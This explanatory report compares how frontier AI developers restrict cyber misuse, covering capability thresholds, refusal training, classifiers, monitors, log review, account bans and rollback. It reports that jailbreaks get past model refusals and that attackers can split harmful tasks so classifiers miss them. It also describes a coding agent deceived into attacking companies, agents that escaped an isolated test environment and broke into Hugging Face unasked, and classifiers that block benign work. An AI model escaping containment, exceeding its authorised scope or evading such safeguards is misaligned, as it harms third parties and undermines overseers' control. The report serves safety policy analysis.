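# How frontier AI developers restrict cyber misuse: blocked requests, rollback and staged access compared

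## What are cyber safeguards, and what are they made of?

Cyber safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to keep people from using its models to break into computer systems. They became pressing in February 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity ability under its own safety framework. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in the framework's top class, "Critical", because the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to use them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and other developers each protect such models with their own mix of training, automated filters, monitoring, access rules and enforcement. The mix used for one released model is its safeguard regime.

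### Why the text of a request is not enough

A programmer might ask a model to "find the vulnerability in this code" in order to fix it, while an attacker might ask the same thing in order to exploit it. Both want the same correct answer, and if the code is open source, the attacker may well paste in exactly the same lines. OpenAI used almost the same request as an example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith work.

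People in the field call such a task dual use because it serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic explained in a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither fact is in the code, and the user may lie about them. In August, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies after telling it that the break-in was only a simulation, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

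A developer that always answers a request that could serve either attack or defense will help some attackers, while one that never answers it will leave software maintainers without a tool they badly need. Developers use the rest of their safeguards to get the context missing from the request, or to manage without it.

### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose a program that opens image files uses the size listed in each file without checking it. If the listed size is too small, the program writes data past the end of the memory it has set aside. The missing check is the flaw, or vulnerability. Whoever finds it can often demonstrate it with a file that crashes the program, and a maintainer may need little more than that file to fix it.

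Writing an exploit takes further work, because the author has to make the program carry out chosen instructions instead of crashing. Modern browsers and operating systems have several defences against this, so the author often has to chain two or more flaws together. In an attack, an intruder uses the exploit to get into one of the victim's machines, gains administrator rights, moves to other machines without alerting security staff, and steals or destroys something.

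The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports separate tests of these abilities. SEC-bench Pro measures whether a model can discover flaws in the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers. ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model scores only if its exploit runs code on the target. CyScenarioBench consists of long offensive tasks. Astra solved nine out of ten of them at least once, compared with six out of ten for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

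Some steps are harder than others. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI judged that model better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and warned that the advantage this gives defenders might shrink. Models have since improved quickly at writing exploits. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on an internal OpenAI test with recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But results depend heavily on test conditions. When OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to attack a browser, the model produced a working exploit in 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the commercial version's protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours.

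The best public evidence on complete attacks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the test measured the abilities that those safeguards have to contain. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

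Developers can let a model find vulnerabilities while restricting its help with exploiting them. Anthropic lets Fable 5 do a good deal of flaw-finding, because defenders cannot work without it, but blocks it from generating exploits automatically. This distinction does not fully separate attackers from defenders. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that repairs the flaw, and professionals hired to test a company's defences need exploits too.

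### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Developers mostly leave dangerous cyber knowledge in their models and control how people access it, because removing it has limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains in its report on mitigations that removing everything an attacker could use would make a model much less useful for legitimate security work, and that a model can piece together a missing ability from harmless material.

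The Next Web published figures on GPT-5.6 that show how much depends on the controls. In categories such as exploit-chain development and authentication bypass, the specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of requests, while Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5%. The Next Web describes the underlying model as the same.

**Access.** The earliest check takes place before a user sends any prompt. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI likewise offered its specialised GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers at first. Such trusted access places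 fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, and the check gives the developer context that a prompt lacks. A developer can also stage access over time, starting with a few closely watched users and adding more as the controls are shown to work.

Vetting confirms a user's identity only at the time of the check. It does not show what the user requests later, or whether someone else has taken over the account. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers require users with enhanced access to follow good security practices, so that others cannot gain access through them.

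**Refusal training.** If an ordinary subscriber sends the request about the vulnerable code, the next safeguard is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the example of a clearly malicious request, such as stealing credentials. The request about the vulnerable code is neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless, so a model with access only to the conversation will probably help.

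According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods of refusal training change a model's surface behaviour but leave the underlying ability intact, so a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards) can bring it back out. Training harder against jailbreaks may make the model refuse legitimate requests. The refusal rates in system cards don't always cover all of a product's safeguards. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests on the model without the product's filters, and notes that they measure only one layer.

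Those filters are **safety classifiers**, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers during use and can stop them. The Frontier Model Forum compares several ways developers build them. Developers can instruct an existing language model to judge each exchange, which is easy to set up but takes computing time and slows the answer. They can train a dedicated classifier, which can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Or they can use a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal calculations instead of its words. Probes are fast and need little computing power, and they may detect problems that the text does not show, but they generally need retraining for every new version of the model.

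A classifier decides independently of the main model, so it can still block a request after a user has persuaded the model to help. But like the model, it has trouble with context. It can also miss a harmful task split into parts that look harmless individually or come from different accounts. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, which addresses part of this problem.

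The classifier cannot tell whether a request comes from a maintainer or an attacker, so the developer has to choose between blocking some legitimate requests and letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Every legitimate request blocked this way is a false positive. Whether our request passes would depend on the flaw, because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only a top expert would spot.

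**Review of logs.** Developers may keep records of answered requests, and reviewing them later can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows. For example, one request to find a flaw is weak evidence of misuse, but the evidence is stronger if the same account asks about the software of thirty unrelated companies in one week. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers can use old logs to find what their classifiers miss, and that human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems do. However, the user already has the answer by the time the logs are reviewed. Human review is also slow and expensive, and somebody has to store the data. Anthropic's standard retention period for Fable 5.2 is 30 days, as Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reported, and a private trial is testing safety checks that leave the data on the business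 customer's own systems.

**Action against accounts.** Finally, the developer can act on what it has learned. The Frontier Model Forum describes responses ranging from stopping an answer or ending a session to informing the police. A milder measure is to tighten the earlier layers for some accounts. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and widens the context that its monitoring covers for them. These measures affect only future requests, and they apply to accounts rather than people, so a banned user can return under another name unless the developer checks identities properly.

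### Three scales of rollback

"Rollback" here means any step by which a developer who suspects misuse returns a user to a lesser capability. It happens on three very different scales.

Developers can roll back a single request, an account or a whole release. When they roll back a request, a weaker model answers it, which is usually called fallback. With Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, an earlier Opus model answers whatever the classifiers flag. Rolling back an account means restricting or banning one customer. Rolling back a release removes the model for everyone, including defenders who are under no suspicion. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, government directives forced Anthropic to pull earlier versions of its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 worldwide.

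The terms in use blur these distinctions. Mediasat repeats Anthropic's figure that "blocks" fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, but another model answers those blocked requests. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI uses "pause" both for halting its own training runs for two weeks and for interrupting a customer's task.

Postponements add to the confusion because reports differ on what was delayed. On 30 November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to a model's public release. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, described the same announcement as moving pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur's account is more specific. In a passage CyberScoop quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said the company had recently held back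 new frontier models from release until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Neither the pre-training delay nor the pause in releases is a rollback, because no user lost anything they already had.

### Misuse by people and unauthorised acts by models

OpenAI plans for models causing harm that no user asked for, as well as for people misusing them. The standard example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that it could test the models' full abilities. It acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

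Neither vetting users nor a ban would have prevented that. The remedies are to train the model to stay within its authorised scope, isolate it, and monitor its reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The Cursor case is different because people chose the victims, even though the agent was deceived about what it was doing.

Astra runs with misuse safeguards and a separate monitor for unauthorised actions. OpenAI warns that either may interrupt legitimate work, and it can be hard for customers to tell which one did. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If it stops a task run through the programming interface, the task ends. A count of interrupted tasks is therefore a poor measure of misuse unless it shows which system interrupted each task.

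### The models

The table lists the models that matter most for the comparison, as of December 2026. The newest are GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released together on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The dates for Google's models come from launch reports by iClarified and 9to5Google.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Place in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
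| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | First model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.5 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 | Had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By June | High; began as a limited preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | First model at the Critical level |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Specialised model for approved customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Both Critical; stricter cyber defaults than GPT-6 Astra |
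| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April | AISI tested its attack ability in April |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Pulled after government directives; Fable 5 later redeployed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Answers biology requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers flag |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | Predecessors of the 5.2 pair |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Anthropic's recommendation for everyday tasks |
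| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | One model; Fable for all users, Mythos for vetted organisations |
| **Google** | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September | Cyber version of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (announced) | Restricted access at first |

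## When does a developer decide that a model needs special cyber restrictions?

OpenAI first assesses what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. If that ability reaches a level the company has defined in advance, called a capability threshold, OpenAI requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and the company applied both for the first time in 2026. Anthropic has relied more on case-by-case judgement. Even at OpenAI, the threshold a model reaches does not by itself determine who can use it.

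### OpenAI's two thresholds

A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The main concern is volume, because a High model would let attackers do far more of what they already do.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

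- With suitable tools, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainer does not know about) and write working exploits for them without human help. It must be able to do this at all severity levels and in many hardened critical systems, meaning important systems with strong defences.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the attack from start to finish.

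At this level, OpenAI is worried about a new kind of threat, such as one person using a model to hack military or industrial systems. The definition leaves room for judgement because it gives no number for "many".

Both thresholds concern severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, covers much smaller disasters, those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Yet its top cyber tier repeats the two Critical conditions almost word for word and its middle tier closely follows High, so it does not require safeguards at a lower level of ability.

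Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must secure the model during development. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

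The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Company leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts only advise. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the arrangement more loosely, saying the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations.

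OpenAI also allows itself to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

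OpenAI first applied the High cyber threshold on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

To decide whether a model needs special cyber restrictions, OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested each skill separately. For exploits, the model solved professional "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to recover hidden text. For automation, it attacked simulated networks in Cyber Range. For consistency, CVE-Bench measured how reliably it could exploit real flaws in web applications.

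Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, though most of the improvement came from one of them:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios solved | 53% | 80% |

A Cyber Range scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so the 80% result is weak evidence of reliability. The simulated networks also lacked the defences and monitoring that might stop a real intruder, and the model still failed a scenario that required it to evade security software. OpenAI said that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

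Outside testing was also inconclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long CyScenarioBench tasks run by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. On Irregular's shorter challenges, its success rate in network attacks was 86%, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it did only about as well as the older model at finding and exploiting flaws and at evading defences.

Once a model passes the warning tests, OpenAI applies the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this practice, and the February decision reflects it, so I would not read that decision as proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate serious attacks.

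### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Six months later, OpenAI applied this reasoning to the higher threshold. On 7 August, after a few days of new test results, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, it formally designated Astra Critical.

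Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 high-severity flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. OpenAI ran this test with the looser restrictions it gives approved defenders, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the model to do.

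Exploiting a known flaw, even a recent one, is not enough for a Critical rating. But during the V8 test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit, which is directly relevant to the first Critical condition.

The expert-led tests are even more directly relevant. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra an initial goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. One test produced the browser exploit described in the previous section. In another, OpenAI reports, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

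In another internal test with more targets, OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on software similar to what it uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Success here is weaker evidence than breaking a hardened browser, because OpenAI does not rely on this software as its main line of defence.

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the rating. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

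OpenAI's explanation of the rating follows the first condition in the definition, which requires success against many hardened systems. Its published account of the expert-led tests describes two such systems, a browser and an operating system. Both are important targets, but two is not obviously "many", and Irregular's findings give some reason for caution.

There is also evidence for the second condition, on complete attacks. Astra solved nine out of ten tasks on CyScenarioBench seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none, although Astra's average success rate was only 59%. The AI Security Institute's later result on its simulated company network is further evidence.

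There is strong evidence that Astra was far more capable than earlier High models, but weaker evidence that it fully met the Critical definition. Under its precautionary approach, OpenAI did not need to prove that Astra met the definition before acting.

### What the Critical threshold changed

The stricter rules took effect in August, before OpenAI had confirmed the rating. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

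OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August.

The threshold explains only part of the delay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The company would probably have tightened its research systems after that incident even if Astra had tested as High.

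It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. It did not stop all work on Astra, and it did not publicly set out the risks that safeguards for a Critical model must cover until 1 September, in the same post that announced the rating. One could argue that the August security requirements were already the specification, so OpenAI was right to stop only the work that failed to meet them.

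The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI already had a threshold to apply to Astra, but worked out much of what it required while developing the model.

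Before release, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards would stop people from using Astra for the attacks in the Critical definition. It considered three disasters in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It assessed whole campaigns as well as single requests. The Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

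### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's 2025 versions set formal thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but not for cyber operations, which Anthropic promised only to keep investigating. The company therefore had to decide on cyber restrictions model by model.

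Anthropic's limit on which flaws Fable 5 may find depends on what other widely available models can do, and therefore on what attackers can already get elsewhere. That limit will presumably move as other models improve, whereas OpenAI's thresholds stay the same unless the company rewrites them.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a formal cyber threshold in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before making such a model generally available, the company has to prepare a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable), and an internal governance body has to approve it. Unlike OpenAI's Critical level, this threshold does not require the model to work without human help, so a model that made skilled human attackers much more dangerous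 could also reach it.

### Similar abilities, different releases

Cyber ability alone does not determine how widely a developer releases a model. The AI Security Institute measured GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview at similar levels of cyber ability, but in spring 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

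OpenAI's decision followed from its framework. GPT-5.5 was below Critical, and even a High model can be released publicly once the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic wanted defenders to have time with Mythos Preview first, and it did not yet have the safeguards it wanted for a general release. In June it released Fable 5 more widely, with classifiers to block the most dangerous cyber requests. The two companies may have largely agreed on their models' capabilities but differed over whether their safeguards were ready and how much of a head start defenders needed.

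OpenAI's own releases vary in the same way. It treated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it gave logged-in users GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default and first released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview. It designated GPT-6 Astra Critical, a higher rating, yet began releasing it two days later, reserving its most advanced cyber uses for a small group of testers. OpenAI then held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In November it released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

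OpenAI's thresholds are therefore a much better guide to when it must have stronger safeguards than to who gets a model. Release depends on whether the company believes those safeguards will work, and outsiders have less information for checking that judgment. They can compare Astra's test results with the published definition of Critical, but OpenAI based its decision to release the model on an internal report and published only a summary, leaving out details that might help attackers.

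## Which cyber requests does each developer block?

For ordinary users, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will all help fix security flaws but refuse to write working exploits. They differ on requests that fall between these, such as analysing malware, scanning other people's systems or looking for undiscovered flaws. Anthropic's limits are the clearest because it has published a long list of examples.

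An ordinary user here means anyone the developer has not vetted. "Block" includes fallback to a weaker model, so a blocked user may still get some help.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published its list after restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026. The list describes what Anthropic wants its classifiers to do, and the company warned that it might change them as it learned from real use. Anthropic generally blocks tasks more firmly the more they help attackers compared with defenders.

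*Prohibited use* is the most dangerous category. It includes writing ransomware, tampering with the machinery of a power grid or a medical device, and getting malware past antivirus software. Anthropic wants to block every such request. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. A security team might, for example, try to evade its own alarms to test them. Anthropic still prohibits these techniques because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

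*High-risk dual use* covers everyday professional work that closely resembles an attack. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its own systems, and they write exploits, gain administrator rights and move from machine to machine as an intruder would. Anthropic also includes bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and security assessments of industrial control systems and interbank payment networks. It expects to block all of this on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

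The difference between these two categories matters mainly to professionals. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as of July 2026, vetted users could get blocks lifted for high-risk dual use but not for prohibited use.

*Low-risk dual use* covers requests that are more defensive than offensive, such as scanning a publicly accessible system to see what services it runs, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic is not very worried about these requests and expects to allow many of them, but still blocks "a large fraction".

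*Benign use* includes fixing a flaw that someone has already identified, configuring a firewall, and reverse-engineering malware (taking a sample apart to learn what it does). The classifiers are supposed to allow these requests, and Anthropic counts blocking one as a probable false positive.

Prohibited cyber requests can be hard to separate from other requests. Taking malware apart is benign, but debugging or modifying it is prohibited, and an analyst may have to modify a sample by disabling its self-protection before it will run in a laboratory. Phishing (sending deceptive messages) is prohibited when the message delivers malware. If the message only tricks the reader into sending money, it counts as fraud, which Anthropic leaves outside its cyber classifiers.

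### Flaws that other models cannot find

Anthropic classifies looking for unknown flaws as low-risk dual use if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and as high-risk dual use otherwise. It calls the high-risk kind "high-uplift vulnerability finding", where uplift means the ability a model gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide.

Anthropic defends allowing the rest by citing a view long held by security researchers and the US government that responsibly disclosing a flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. But if a jailbreak let Fable 5 reliably find flaws that no other model could, attackers would gain a capability they could not get elsewhere.

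The rule is difficult to apply during a conversation because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it. If a user pastes in ten thousand lines of code and asks what is wrong, the flaw could be a missing size check or a subtle error that experts have missed for years. A classifier that reads the answer can wait until the flaw appears, but it then has to estimate whether a rival model would also have found it.

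### The safety margin

Suppose a classifier scored every request from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looked. If the developer blocked everything above 50, a harmful request that scored 40 would get through. Lowering the limit to 20 would catch it, but would also block every legitimate request that scored between 20 and 50, the range that makes up the safety margin. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes this trade-off.

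Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company knew Fable 5's wider margin would frustrate users but accepted this so it could offer everyone the model's other abilities, such as programming and scientific research.

The wide margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit may yield only an answer that Anthropic considers probably harmless, whereas without the margin it would yield harmful help. On 30 June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was of this minor kind.

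Because of the margin, users cannot tell from the four categories whether a particular low-risk request will pass, and even benign requests may fail. A critic quoted by SecurityBrief US found that terms such as "CVE", the label for entries in a public catalogue of known flaws, frequently triggered Fable 5's fallback, although Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign.

### Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and the later Fable models

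Anthropic's July rules for its Opus and Sonnet models blocked prohibited use and high-risk dual use, as on Fable 5, but did not list low-risk dual use as blocked.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help article current in September 2026, the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may flag exploit generation, penetration testing and vulnerability scanning of binaries. A binary is a program in the form a computer runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. Users can still have Opus scan source code for vulnerabilities.

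So the stated limit on flaw-finding depends on whether the software is source code or a binary, whereas on Fable 5 it depends on how hard the flaw is to find. A plausible reason is that companies usually hold the source code of their own products, while outsiders usually have only the binary. This is a rough guide to intentions, because anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, and a hospital checking software it has bought may have only the binary. Still, a classifier can recognise a binary far more easily than it can judge how hard a flaw is to find.

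The classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so material the user did not type may trigger a fallback. Anthropic also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is, so two people who send the same request may get different treatment.

Fable 5.1, released in September, had the same restrictions as Fable 5.2, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*. Both block penetration testing, exploit generation and some vulnerability research on binaries. These named limits look much like those of Opus 5.5. In practice, Fable 5.1 blocked more than these categories. TecnoAndroid reports that its classifiers treated a simple request for access to a cloud server as high-risk, even though Fable had set up the account.

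Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company claims that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the classifiers must have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. But a narrower safety margin would also reduce blocks, and the 60% figure is consistent with either explanation.

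According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, as of 2 December 2026, users without verification can review code, patch known issues and triage security alerts with the generally available models. They may need verification to validate exploits or run authorised penetration tests. Anthropic also lists malware analysis among the uses of its lowest verified tier, although it had classed malware reverse engineering as benign on Fable 5. Unverified users may still be allowed to analyse malware, because verification is also meant to reduce mistaken interruptions of permitted work.

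### OpenAI: from suspicious activity to refused tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and relied on automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity. It did not publish a detailed list of forbidden tasks with the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its developer documentation as of June 2026, gives penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence (studying what attackers are doing) as examples of work that can help attackers or defenders.

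OpenAI did not ban any of these five activities on GPT-5.3-Codex. But if the monitors misclassified a professional's work as an attack, an older model might answer instead. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. Users could do a good deal of offensive-looking work, but could not be sure in advance which requests the monitors would flag.

In the tests that The Next Web reported, GPT-5.6 Sol was much stricter on offensive tasks, completing almost none of them with its standard safeguards. The tests measured the model's behaviour, so they don't show where OpenAI drew the line between permitted and refused tasks.

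OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-6 Astra. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), it said general users could use the model for secure code review and patching, but the model would refuse more advanced tasks, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, often by making the target program do something harmless but unauthorised, such as opening the calculator. Maintainers use these exploits to tell real reports from false alarms, but an attacker can adapt one to cause harm.

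OpenAI promised to loosen the safeguards through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. It expected this to enable more work on validating flaws, analysing malware and detection engineering (writing the rules that alert a security team to an attack). Ordinary Astra users evidently could not count on help with these tasks at launch. The inclusion of detection engineering is surprising, because its purpose is to catch intruders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* later described the company's specialised model for approved customers as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws.

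Astra applies these limits more strictly to ordinary users whose accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. The newer GPT-6.2 models also have stricter defaults, so a task OpenAI allowed in September may not be available on its December models.

OpenAI does not rely on a list of blocked tasks. In its post on strengthening cyber resilience, it argued that cybersecurity touches almost every field, so restricting knowledge cannot be the only safeguard. A list strict enough to stop every attack would also hinder ordinary programming and system administration.

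### Google's rule for Gemini 4 Argon

At the restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon, Google said it had designed the model to refuse requests that could facilitate cyberattacks, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google also promotes Argon for finding software flaws, which a literal reading of that restriction would rule out, since an attack often begins with a flaw. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* says the model was trained to detect, verify and fix flaws on its own, and that it found a vulnerability other frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

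The general release in mid-October made the rule somewhat clearer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security on 13 October. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reported that in Google's internal evaluations the model refused dangerous requests, such as writing exploit code, and that it could find vulnerabilities and write patches. This is close to the limit OpenAI set for Astra in September.

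According to Punto Informatico, Argon's safeguards check each request against the rest of the conversation, use internal components to detect inputs that only seem harmless, and continuously monitor the model's reasoning. This monitoring can stop a conversation once it becomes problematic. A request to find a flaw might therefore be allowed at the start of a conversation but blocked later, after the user has revealed its purpose.

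### Eight tasks compared

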